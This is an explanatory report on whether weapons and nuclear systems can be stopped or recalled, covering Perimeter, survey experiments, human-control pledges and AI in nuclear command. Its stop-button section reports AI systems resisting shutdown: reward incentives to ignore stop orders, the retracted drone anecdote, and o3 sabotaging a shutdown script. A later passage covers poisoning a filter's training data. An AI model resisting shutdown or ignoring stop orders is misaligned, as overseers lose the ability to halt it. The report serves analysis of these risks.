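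This second worry became a public dispute in Europe in March 2025, after the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing some intelligence with it. A spokesman for the German defence company Hensoldt told the newspaper Bild that a kill switch in the American-made F-35 fighter was more than a rumour. The office that runs the F-35 programme denied that any such switch existed, and Belgium's chief of defence said he had no sign of one and that the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft. Nobody produced evidence of a switch, but Portugal's defence minister still cited America's unpredictability when discussing whether Portugal should buy the aircraft.

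The United States can probably limit what other countries do with the F-35 without a hidden switch, because most operators depend on it for spare parts, software updates and the data files that help the aircraft recognise enemy radars. Withholding these would make a fleet less useful over weeks or months. It would not recall an aircraft already in the air, so the United States could use this dependence to influence a war but not to stop a particular attack.

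A supplier can act much faster when it runs the control link. By early 2026 Russian forces were mounting terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, on attack drones, partly because the satellite link is hard to jam. In February, at Ukraine's request, SpaceX began blocking terminals in Ukraine that were not on an approved list. SpaceX could do this without breaking codes or jamming signals because it ran the service the drones relied on.

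The American government does not accept such a switch in its own weapons. The June memorandum bars suppliers from being able to disable military AI, a rule that followed a dispute with the AI company Anthropic. Liang reports that in February and March the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic after it refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. A country buying American aircraft could reasonably ask for the same guarantee that the United States demands from its suppliers, and a seller who gave it could not keep Zittrain's switch.

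### When the software disregards a stop order

In the cases so far, the stop order failed because it did not arrive or because the receiver rejected it. An order might also arrive and pass every check but have no effect, because the software controlling the weapon does not act on it. AI researchers call this the stop button problem. Software trained to achieve a goal may learn that being stopped would prevent it from doing so.

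Suppose that training gives a weapon's software one point for each target destroyed and nothing for obeying a stop order. The software hits 80 per cent of the targets it attacks, and operators order a stop in one attack out of 20. Software that obeys these orders earns an average of 0.76 points per attack, while software that ignores them earns 0.80, so training that rewards a higher score will favour ignoring them.

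Awarding the software points for obeying stop orders helps, but the amount is hard to get right. If it gets fewer than 0.8 points per stop, it still does better by carrying on. If it gets more, it does better when people stop it, so it might learn to provoke stop orders, for example by steering towards something its operator will want to protect. At exactly 0.8 the two outcomes are worth the same, but Nate Soares and colleagues found in 2015 that software made indifferent in this way also has no incentive to keep its stop mechanism working.

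Colijn and Podar (2025) describe a hypothetical scenario in which an autonomous weapon disregards a stop order. A better-known hypothetical case comes from US Air Force Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who told a London conference in May 2023 about a simulated drone that learned to attack its operator for vetoing its targets and then, when trained not to, destroyed the tower that carried the operator's orders. He later said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment, and the Air Force denied running any such simulation.

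An experiment with software that controls no weapons showed that a trained AI model can interfere with a stop mechanism. In May 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, gave AI models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, even though its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. This result doesn't indicate how often a weapon would interfere. The guidance kits in Ukraine are much simpler than these models. They follow a patch of an image, which doesn't require a model of the operator or of what a stop order would mean.

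Headquarters may be unable to tell whether a recall order was blocked or was received but not carried out, because the weapon flies on in both cases. An authenticated acknowledgement from the receiver would help distinguish the two. If the receiver acknowledges the order but the weapon flies on, the fault lies after the receiver, in the software or the machinery. If no acknowledgement arrives, either the order or the reply may have been lost.

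More transmitter power, a fibre-optic cable or a better code can get an order to the weapon, but none of them ensures that the software carries it out. To ensure that a stop order takes effect, it has to bypass the guidance software, as it does on a test range. A drone could have a separate circuit that cuts the motor and disarms the warhead when it receives the order. The guidance software could not prevent this unless it could switch off the circuit's receiver or block its antenna. But the circuit could still be jammed, and anyone who stole its code could use it.

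## What happens to recall when a nuclear system is built to act after contact is lost?

American bomber crews who heard nothing turned back before they reached the Soviet Union. A dead-hand system instead makes silence a reason to attack, because it enables nuclear retaliation when national leaders appear to have been killed or cut off. The best-known example is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union put on combat duty in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today (2012), and which Russia still has.

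The Soviet Union wanted such a system because it planned to absorb a nuclear attack before answering it. Pavel Podvig (2025) explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that Soviet radars could not detect incoming missiles early enough to make launching on warning safe, while many silo missiles would probably survive the attack. But a strike on Moscow might have killed everyone with the authority to order the retaliation.

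### From crisis to launch

Strictly speaking, Perimeter is a set of rockets that carry launch orders, though people often use the name for the whole arrangement. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of a 2001 book that Podvig edited, and his later work describe roughly these steps:

1. *Activation.* In peacetime the equipment physically cannot carry out a launch order. In a severe crisis, or after a warning of attack, the leaders send a "preliminary command". This connects the communication channels, and it can authorise a reserve command post to order a launch later if certain conditions are met.
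2. *Explosions.* Sensors look for the effects of nuclear explosions on national territory, such as seismic shocks.
3. *Contact.* Equipment at the reserve post tests whether it can still reach the leaders and the General Staff's central command post. If it can, the decision stays with the leaders.
4. *Transfer of authority.* If there have been explosions and contact is lost, officers at the reserve post, which may be a deep bunker, can order a launch with their own codes.
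5. *Command rockets.* Rockets carrying radio transmitters take off and broadcast the order and the unlock codes for 20 to 50 minutes as they fly over the missile fields. Surviving silo missiles can then launch without any action by their crews.

Silence alone is therefore not enough. The reserve post also needs signs of nuclear explosions and authority that the leaders gave in advance.

The command rockets are the part of Perimeter with the strongest evidence. On 13 November 1984, US intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) reconstructs the event from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials corroborated key details. A simulated war room in Leningrad sent a message to a radio station near Moscow, which ordered the launch of a command rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site. From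 space, the rocket relayed the order to an SS-18 missile, which left its silo and flew towards Kamchatka. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter existed, according to Il Giornale's *Putin rispolvera la "Mano Morta"*.

Sources disagree about when the leaders would activate the system. Barrett, in the 2016 RAND report *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, describes them switching it on in a crisis. Podvig thinks they would normally wait until sensors had detected a missile attack. The difference matters because a crisis can last for weeks, and an accident during that time could look like an attack.

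### How automatic is it?

Blair described a system in which a small team carried out some mechanical procedures and machines did everything else. Podvig says the system has never operated in an automatic mode. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing two kinds of automation. Both agree that missiles could fire without their local crews once an order had gone out, but they dispute whether a machine could also give the order.

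A Soviet document from 1985 supports Podvig. *Dr Strangelove meets reality* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2006) reports that Oleg Belyakov, head of the Communist Party's department for military industry, complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had received too little attention. He probably would not have complained if the country had just put such a system into service.

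The original plan for Perimeter, however, was more automatic. Leaders could activate the system at the first signs of an attack, and the command rockets would then launch automatically unless the command post received a stop order within a set time. This would have protected against decapitation while letting leaders cancel after a false alarm. But the 2001 chapter reports that the planners rejected it, taking into account the chance that nobody would be able to stop the process once it had begun.

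They had good reason to worry, because if a stop order got through 99 times in 100, and leaders activated the system in ten false alarms, there would be almost a 10 per cent chance of at least one unwanted nuclear war. Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. A timer that triggered a launch when the link broke seems unlikely to have met that standard.

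The automatic option may still have survived in some form. In *Is the Dead Hand back?*, Podvig (2026) quotes Victor Khalin, a retired general who worked on a recent upgrade, as saying the system can now work "both in automated and in automatic mode". Podvig adds that this capability also existed in the 1980s. In 2006 he wrote that the Soviet Union never built an automatic system, so he seems to have changed his view of the equipment, but not of how the military used it.

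Podvig also doubts that the distinction matters much at this stage. If an officer deep in a mountain has orders to turn a key when a red light comes on, connecting the light directly to the key changes little. This holds only if the officer would always obey. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 Soviet missile command centres, and the crews at all but one recognised it as a mistake. But they were judging a strange order in peacetime, and an officer who has just felt a nuclear explosion has much less reason to suspect a fault.

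### Is it still in use?

In September 2026 Danwatch, the Sunday Times and the Dossier Center reported a large expansion of Object 1335, a command bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Digi24's *Obiectul 1335 de sub Muntele Apocalipsei* relays Danwatch's finding that between 2018 and 2024 the Russian military bought more than 600 kilometres of electric cable for the site and enough steel to build three Eiffel Towers.

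Many news organisations treated this as the return of the Dead Hand. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) carried Podvig's objection that Russia had never deactivated it. He points to a poster on the bunker's history, found by the Dossier Center, which dates the start of construction to 1982 and describes work continuing ever since. The purchases of steel and cable are good evidence of a major building project, but they don't show whether a person or an automatic system gives the launch order.

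### Silence as evidence of an attack

Once the leaders have activated Perimeter, communication failures have nearly the opposite effect from the one they had on bombers:

| Event | Bomber waiting for an attack order | Perimeter after activation |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy jams the link to the leaders | The crew turns back | One condition for launch is met |
| A cable breaks | The crew turns back | One condition for launch is met |
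| Living leaders send a message without a valid code | The crew turns back | The officers may conclude that the leaders are dead |
| An enemy sends a convincing forgery | The crew may attack | The officers may hold back retaliation |

An enemy might jam or hack Russian command links to prevent a nuclear launch, but this could backfire against a dead-hand system. Barrett warns that the system's operators might interpret a cyberattack, or an electromagnetic pulse that disabled their communications, as part of a larger nuclear strike. Keeping the system off the internet helps, but someone can still carry a virus in on a removable drive, as happened to classified US military systems in 2008.

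The last two rows of the table conflict. For a dead-hand system, proof that the leaders are alive acts as a stop order. An attacker who had just killed them would therefore want to broadcast a message in their name, and a test strict enough to catch it would also reject a defence minister who had survived without the right code. Rejecting a doubtful message from Moscow brings the officers in the bunker closer to launching, whereas bomber crews who rejected a doubtful attack order went home.

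Published accounts describe the codes that authenticate a Russian launch order, but not how officers at a reserve post would authenticate an order to stand down. There may be an undisclosed procedure. Anyone who stole a stand-down code could use it to suppress the whole retaliation. General Power saw the same danger in recall devices for missiles.

### Who could stop it, and when?

The leaders can stop the process most easily by never sending the preliminary command, but they might send it fairly readily because it is not a launch order. In September 1983, the duty officer Stanislav Petrov reported a false alarm as an error. Podvig thinks that even if the General Staff had believed the alarm, it would have led at most to a preliminary command. The Soviet Union would then have waited for explosions that would not have come.

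After activation, the leaders keep control as long as their links work. The journalist Nicholas Thompson, interviewed on KPBS (2009), said the system shuts itself off if it can reach the defence ministry. This makes recall easy after a false alarm in peacetime. After a real explosion, however, the leaders would need cables and antennas that the explosion may have destroyed to recall it.

If contact is lost, only the officers at the reserve post can stop a launch, by declining to order it. Podvig says outsiders don't know how much freedom they have. Thompson describes the person in charge as a junior official, whereas Barrett suggests it might be a defence official who moved into the bunker when the crisis began. A senior official would probably feel freer to wait than a junior one.

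Once the command rockets are in the air, the silo missiles can fire without their crews, and Blair believed that even truck-mounted missiles would launch automatically. The rockets' signal would probably also reach submarines and bombers, whose crews might still refuse to fire. None of these accounts mentions a signal that would cancel the rockets' launch order, and the nuclear missiles cannot be recalled once launched.

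### RAND's fault tree

Barrett used a fault tree to work out how Perimeter could start a war by mistake. A fault tree begins with a disaster and traces back the events that could combine to cause it. For a mistaken Perimeter launch, all of the following have to happen:

- Russian leaders believe that they are in a crisis or a conventional war with the United States.
- They have a working Perimeter system and activate it.
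- The sensors register an apparent nuclear explosion near Moscow, caused by a meteor or a terrorist's bomb.
- Nuclear command communications fail at about the same time, because of a cyberattack, criminal activity or an accident.
- The officer in the bunker lets the launch proceed.

Requiring several events at once gives good protection if they are unrelated. The tree includes no probabilities, but Barrett's figures for meteors allow a rough estimate. About eight meteors a year explode worldwide with the energy of at least a kiloton of TNT. If they fall evenly over the globe, one explodes within 100 kilometres of Moscow about every 2,000 years, and the chance of one during a 30-day crisis is about 1 in 25,000. If the command links are down for one hour of that month, the chance that a meteor explodes there during that hour is about 1 in 18 million. Even then, the meteor would not produce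 the burst of radioactivity that, according to Barrett, the sensors also measure.

A terrorist's bomb is much more dangerous, because a single explosion can both trigger the sensors and cut the links. In Barrett's scenario, Russia has activated Perimeter during a standoff with NATO, and heavy traffic and cyberattacks are already disrupting its communications. Terrorists explode a nuclear bomb near Washington and, two minutes later, another in the Moscow region. The officer in the bunker feels the blast, sees the sensors register it as nuclear and loses contact with headquarters. The console shows that every condition is met. The officer can launch within the next hour, but does not know about the explosion near Washington, which would be the best clue that the Americans were not responsible.

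In this case the conditions that were supposed to confirm each other have a single cause, and the only safeguard left is one person with almost no information. Requiring several explosions in different places would help prevent a mistaken launch. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to answer a single detonation, assuming it was an accident. But under that requirement, a small, accurate strike on the leadership, which a dead-hand system exists to deter, might not trigger retaliation.

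### The case for a threat that nobody can call off

Some strategists would see the difficulty of stopping such a system as an advantage. A leader who threatens nuclear war against another nuclear power is threatening something close to suicide, so the other side may not believe it. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) applies this to automated launch systems, arguing that a computer will carry out the threat even if doing so is irrational, unless somebody programs it to take that into account. A recall channel would remove this advantage by letting the leader back down again.

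A system that commits a country to retaliate deters an adversary only if the adversary knows about it. Belyakov understood this, so his proposal included notifying the other side. Yet the Soviet Union told neither the United States nor its own arms negotiators about Perimeter. Thompson argues that Soviet officials were secretive by habit, feared that the Americans would find a way to disable or trick the system, and had built it mainly to restrain their own side. Leaders with perhaps ten minutes to judge a warning could hold off on launching, knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died.

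If Thompson is right, Perimeter could provide its main benefit without an irrevocable threat. Leaders waiting to see whether a warning is false need assurance that retaliation will follow if they are killed, but they also need to be able to stop it while they are alive. The designers' decision to drop the automatic timer fits these needs.

Russian officials have since used the system as a threat. In August 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy head of Russia's Security Council, reminded President Trump how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be, and Trump responded by ordering two nuclear submarines to new positions.

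A threat that nobody can call off can also cause more wars than it prevents. Suppose one severe crisis in 1,000 would otherwise end in a deliberate nuclear attack, and the threat halves this risk. It then prevents one war in every 2,000 crises. If the system launches by mistake more than once in every 2,000 crises, both countries would be safer without it.

### Do automated threats work better?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people find automated threats more convincing, in three preregistered survey experiments. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. All participants first read an ambiguous warning from Vladimir Putin against using missiles or strike aircraft on Russian forces there, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one form of this threat, humans kept control of the launch, while in the other, artificial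 intelligence would launch automatically when Russia's warning systems detected the attack. Members of the public read one form, and members of parliament read both, in random order.

Being explicit made a clear difference. In the first public sample, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the ambiguous warning, and 56 per cent thought so after an explicit threat. Support for defying Putin fell from 54 to 45 per cent. The evidence that automation added anything further was inconsistent:

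| Automated threat compared with human-controlled threat | UK public, September 2023 (800 people) | UK public, February 2024 (about 1,060 people) | UK members of parliament, October 2024 (117 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry it out | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | 0.56 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Willingness to defy it | Lower: 20 per cent "strongly opposed" defying it, against 10.9 per cent | Lower, but not statistically significant | Lower: support for defying it fell by about 9 points |
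| Perceived risk of an accidental launch | More than 13 points higher | Higher | 1.6 points higher, not statistically significant |

The politicians thought both kinds of threat were about equally likely to be carried out, at a little under 40 per cent, but they were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have expected voters to forgive them more easily for backing down. The effect was small, 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, and with 117 respondents it could easily be larger or smaller in another sample.

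Schwartz and Horowitz told respondents in their first public survey that a computer, and not Putin, would make the final decision. They dropped this sentence from the second survey because a real system might well have an override. The difference in willingness to defy the threat was then no longer statistically significant. An automated threat may therefore get some of its force from the belief that nobody can stop it. However, the two surveys had different respondents, and those in the second still found the automated threat more credible.

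A real government would find it harder to get this effect. The respondents learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, but a real adversary might doubt that it was. The imaginary system also reacted to a conventional attack rather than to lost contact, so the experiments are better evidence about using automation to coerce an opponent than about using it to retaliate after leaders are killed.

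### Should the United States build one?

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the argument, hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to respond to a first strike. Such a strike might cripple the command system before anyone could order retaliation. If retaliation were automatic, an enemy would gain less by striking first.

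Very few scholars support automating nuclear use, and the US government has made commitments to limit it. Even Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who argued in 2021 that artificial intelligence could strengthen nuclear stability in other ways, wanted a human to take every decision to use a weapon. Critics commonly object that warning systems make mistakes, as in 1983, and that engineers have no data from real nuclear wars to train or test a replacement for human judgement. Having an officer check the machine's output may not solve this, since people tend to trust computers too much.

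Hacking is a particular problem for a dead hand, which reacts to lost contact. An attack meant to paralyse an opponent's forces could instead help to trigger their launch. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues in which many players who knew of a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command system exploited it during a crisis.

The United States also has other ways to retaliate after losing its leaders. Blair pointed out in 1993 that American commanders had long held authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions at home, conditions much like Perimeter's. He called this an American version of the doomsday machine that relied less on technology and more on people, and he wanted the president to revoke the authority. Delegation also risks a mistaken launch, but commanders in several places can compare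 what they know, and missiles on submarines at sea do not have to be fired within minutes.

Shorter warning times are a better argument for a system that waits for explosions than for one that launches on warning, because waiting relieves leaders of a hurried decision, whereas launching on warning relies entirely on the warning being right. Podvig therefore worries less about the key in the bunker than about an earlier step, at which computers in both countries already help assess whether an attack has begun. He argues that the people checking that assessment may make no difference if they simply accept it.

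## What does AI change about stopping a nuclear attack?

AI cannot recall an armed ballistic missile, because the missile still has no receiver for a stop order. But leaders can stop an attack by recognising a false warning before they respond to it, cancelling a launch order before crews carry it out, recalling bombers, or holding back later strikes. AI could help with all of these by exposing mistakes sooner, but it could also hide a genuine stop order, make it harder to believe, or leave less time to send it.

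### Where AI is entering nuclear command

In March 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, who leads US Strategic Command, told Congress that AI was "now integral" to its mission because it helps staff interpret vast amounts of data. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball 2026) quotes him to show how quickly AI is spreading through nuclear operations. Scharre and Depp (2026) describe a slower pace, writing in June that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to intelligence analysis, planning and office work. Both accounts may be right. Strategic Command analyses intelligence and plans operations as well as passing on launch orders, so AI can be integral to its work without being used in the equipment that carries those orders.

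The best-documented use of AI here is in warning of an attack. Existing systems track possible missile launches semi-automatically, and people interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software to help the US Space Force reject false missile tracks by checking an object's speed, shape and altitude. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss.

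AI is also entering the cyber defences of NC3, according to Scharre and Depp. The Pentagon used AI in planning to support operations in the 2026 war with Iran. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* draws on contracts and government documents to argue that similar tools are coming to the nuclear arsenal, especially for "left of launch" operations, which try to predict and prevent an enemy launch.

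There is less public evidence about the communications that carry orders. Shanahan (2025), a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems. He saw no evidence at the time that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into such systems, but he was nearly certain that AI would enter the conventional systems around them. The cyber defence work that Scharre and Depp reported nine months later suggests that AI is already starting to move beyond those conventional systems.

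In all these areas, people still make the formal decision to launch or stop. Yet a president with only minutes to act may have little choice but to accept an AI-generated assessment. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* therefore questions what human control means when leaders need AI to keep up.

### Do the pledges cover stopping?

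Nuclear-armed governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but several of the promises deal only with starting an attack. The clearest exception is the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, which covered decisions to end nuclear use as well. Kimball quotes the other pledges in this table:

| Pledge | Key wording | Does it cover stopping? |
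|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use | Yes |
| France, the UK and the US, 2022 | Human control over "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment" | Probably |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | It does not mention it |
| US law, 2024 | "Positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Probably |
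| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, 2025 | AI systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use | Only through a general call for human control |
| Russia, May 2026 | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" | Unclear |
| United States, 2026 | A human "in the loop" for decisions to "initiate or terminate" nuclear use | Yes |

None of this wording requires a government to test whether it can halt an attack. A president can be in the loop, decide to stop an attack, and still fail because the order doesn't arrive.

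Terminating nuclear use also differs from recalling a weapon, since a president could terminate it by ordering no more strikes while the missiles already launched fly on. American doctrine comes closer to recall because, according to Shanahan, it includes carrying out decisions on the "termination, destruction, and disablement" of nuclear weapons among the essential functions of nuclear command. But American commanders have no way to do any of these things to a missile in flight.

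Read literally, the American pledge could make some attacks harder to stop. If software cancelled a pending launch because sensors showed that the supposed enemy attack had not happened, it would break the pledge by terminating nuclear use without a human decision. A government could avoid this problem by having the president approve the cancellation rule in advance, but the pledge's wording does not distinguish an automatic stop from an automatic launch, although the two carry very different risks.

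The Trump administration repeated the previous US administration's promise to keep a human involved in ending nuclear use in a 2026 report for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The understanding with China has received less support. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they planned to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. Either arrangement might help one country tell the other that a launch was a mistake, but neither is a promise about who controls nuclear weapons.

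Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but it did not mention AI or human control. In *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*, Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) reported that Trump's trip produced few tangible results. The declaration does not cancel the 2024 statement, but it was an obvious opportunity to repeat that statement and add Russia to it.

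A 2023 draft of the American-led declaration on responsible military AI included human control over nuclear decisions, but the published version omitted it.

Governments also disagree about what human control means. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) finds no shared definition of "human-in-the-loop" or "human-on-the-loop". Usually, "in the loop" means that the machine waits for a human's approval, and "on the loop" means that it acts unless a human intervenes. The difference matters for stopping an attack because a human who is only on the loop loses control if a jammer blocks the stop order.

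### Proposals to strengthen human control

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. Two months earlier, Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) had suggested some: governments would install automated "firebreaks" to block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation, military officials would report regularly on their use of AI, and independent auditors would check their practices. In a July speech, Kimball gave the example of physically disconnecting early-warning algorithms from launch authority.

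These safeguards would make it harder for software to start a war by itself, but none of Kimball's proposals requires a tested way to halt an attack that people have approved. If the president believes a false warning and approves a launch, that approval satisfies the firebreak and the launch goes ahead. Auditors could discover that nobody had tested a stop order, but only if they were told to check.

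Kimball also proposes that nuclear-armed states give up plans for prompt retaliation, which would help more directly by giving leaders more time to discover a mistake. The 2026 Rome Declaration, an appeal by Nobel laureates and other experts, also calls for longer decision times. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* warns that the declaration's importance will depend on whether governments and companies turn its principles into practical safeguards.

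### Filtering out a genuine stop order

Staff in a nuclear crisis could face far more messages than they can read, many of them false. An AI filter might discard hostile messages and rank the rest by importance. It might also discard a genuine stop order, though so far this concern rests on reasoning about how such software learns.

A genuine recall would look suspicious because it would contradict an order sent minutes earlier, might come from a backup site, and would probably arrive while the network was under attack. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that there is no training data for fighting nuclear wars. The same is true of recalling forces from one, so developers would have to rely on exercises and invented messages to teach the software what a genuine recall looks like.

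A filter could score well in testing and still miss every genuine recall. If 99 of every 100 stop orders in the training data are forgeries, a filter that discards every stop order is right 99 per cent of the time. A filter that only ranks messages can do similar harm by delaying a genuine order. If staff read 20 messages a minute and the filter ranks the stop order 200th, they reach it after ten minutes, which is half of the 20 minutes that Frankel hoped an abort system would give leaders.

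Shanahan warns of a related danger, that a small error in one AI model could spread through the others connected to it. An enemy might cause such an error deliberately, for example by corrupting the filter's training data so that it learns to treat the format of real stop orders as a sign of forgery.

The simplest protection is to let any order with a valid signature bypass the filter. However, the filter might have caught a thief using a stolen code, which cryptography cannot do, by detecting that the order came from an unexpected transmitter. But a president who had just escaped to an aircraft would also be using an unexpected transmitter. As a compromise, the software could attach a warning and leave the decision to people, though this would take some of the time available for stopping the attack.

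### Faked voices and video

AI can imitate a leader's voice and face. Shanahan suggests that adversaries could fabricate statements by political or military leaders during a crisis. In an August 2026 speech reported in Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* (2026), Correll said states were already facing deepfakes designed to influence decisions. He meant influence campaigns, not forged orders to nuclear crews.

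In March 2022, during the conventional war in Ukraine, hackers posted a fake video on a Ukrainian television station's website in which President Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. The video was in effect a forged stop order to an entire army. It was crude, and Zelensky quickly exposed it. A better fake might have taken longer to expose, especially if jamming had kept him from replying. The incident shows that an attacker will try this, but it is weak evidence about whether a nuclear crew would be fooled, because crews have codes for checking their orders.

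The case for ignoring any recall without a code was already strong, and better imitations strengthen it. In the earlier example of a bomber crew that hears the president's voice, the chance that the recall was genuine was only about 1 per cent. If AI raises the enemy's chance of producing a convincing imitation from one in ten to nine in ten, that figure falls to about 0.1 per cent. The crew should fly on in both cases. Better imitations mainly hurt leaders who have survived an attack without their codes, who once had some hope of persuading a subordinate who knew them well.

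An attacker could also use deepfakes against the people who send stop orders. A caller who sounded like the president might persuade an officer to recall the bombers, and the officer would then transmit a genuine code. The crews' authentication would accept the false order because the code was genuine. To prevent this, the officer also has to verify the caller with a code, as the Pentagon does when a president orders a strike.

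Deepfakes would give the leaders of a country under attack another reason to distrust a caller who promises to destroy a missile launched by accident. Governments can reduce this risk by agreeing in peacetime on authenticated channels. The Washington–Moscow hotline carries written messages, which makes it less vulnerable to deepfakes than an ordinary telephone.

### Less time for a stop to be useful

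AI can shorten the period before launch when people identify a target, choose a response and prepare an order. An attack is easiest to stop during this period.

The evidence for this compression comes from conventional war. According to Agahi, AI significantly reduced the time the US military needed for targeting in its 2026 campaign against Iran. On 28 February, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi presents the strike as an example of what can happen when forces rely on AI-generated assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. The case is evidence that faster targeting can leave too little time for checks before an attack. Applying it to nuclear war is an inference, because a nuclear order would pass through different people and procedures.

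AI's effect on a nuclear decision depends on whether the president gets the time it saves. Suppose a president has 12 minutes to respond to a warning, and AI shortens the preceding assessment by four minutes. If the deadline stays the same, the president has 16 minutes and a better chance of noticing a mistake. If planners move the deadline four minutes earlier, the president still has 12 minutes, and anyone who might have objected during the assessment has less time to do so.

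Faster warning in the target country could also make an abort less useful. Suppose a country launches a missile by mistake and destroys it ten minutes later. If the target's leaders need twelve minutes to detect the launch and order retaliation, the abort comes in time. If AI cuts their response time to eight minutes, the abort comes two minutes after the order to retaliate.

### Cyber defences that lock out commanders

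Automated cyber defences respond to an intrusion by disconnecting accounts or machines. AI could do this faster than human staff, but it might also disconnect a commander who was trying to stop an attack. In computer security terms, it would protect the system's integrity by reducing its availability.

For nuclear command, this too is an argument rather than an established fact. AI is used in NC3 cyber defence, but that alone does not show that it locks out legitimate users. In a civilian case in July 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The case shows that a shared defensive product can disable many machines at once, including backups that were supposed to be independent. It does not tell us how often an AI would mistake legitimate users for intruders, because that was not the cause of the crash.

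A lockout is more likely during a real recall than in an ordinary test, because the commander may be using a backup terminal at an unusual hour and sending a command that nobody has sent before. If software wrongly blocks only one in 10,000 routine sessions, that rate may badly understate the risk in a crisis.

Designers could make the software block a suspicious account from releasing weapons before launch but still let the account request a hold. This favours safety, although an intruder could exploit it to delay an intended response. Requiring confirmation from a second site would limit that danger, provided the same software had not disconnected both sites.

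### How AI could make stopping easier

The strongest argument for AI is that it could reduce the need for stop orders by catching false alarms. According to Agahi, software might compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles and look for unusual readings that suggest a broken sensor. Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, so checking for broken sensors addresses a known problem.

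Even a small improvement in accuracy could matter. US warning satellites register about 8,000 infrared events each year, of which only 200 are missile launches. A system that mistakes one in 1,000 of the others for a launch produces about eight false alarms a year, and reducing that error rate tenfold leaves fewer than one. But a filter that rejects false launches can also reject real ones. If it misses one real launch in 1,000, it will miss about one every five years. Most of the missed launches would be tests or space rockets, but the system's operators would not know that in advance.

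The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* suggests that AI could also give leaders more time by processing satellite and radar data faster. After a mistaken launch, the same software could help leaders realise their error while bombers were still in the air. Scharre and Depp write in War on the Rocks that AI could also make retaliatory forces more resilient. Leaders who are confident that those forces will survive have less reason to launch on a warning.

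Most of these benefits have also been argued for but not demonstrated, although developers are working on them, for example with software to reduce false missile tracks. The benefits depend on the checks being independent, since a second check that runs the same model on the same data will usually repeat the first one's error.

People tend to trust computers under stress, which could delay a recall as well as encourage a launch. Recall is a particular concern because leaders who have already launched need a reason to overturn their own decision, and an AI system that helped convince them they were under attack would be a poor source of one.

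AI could also detect intruders who had stolen stop codes or entered the network that sends them. This would address General Power's worry about insiders more directly than a longer code would, because unusual behaviour might expose someone with legitimate access. An alert that leads a second person to check the order preserves the ability to stop an attack, while automatic disconnection may remove it.

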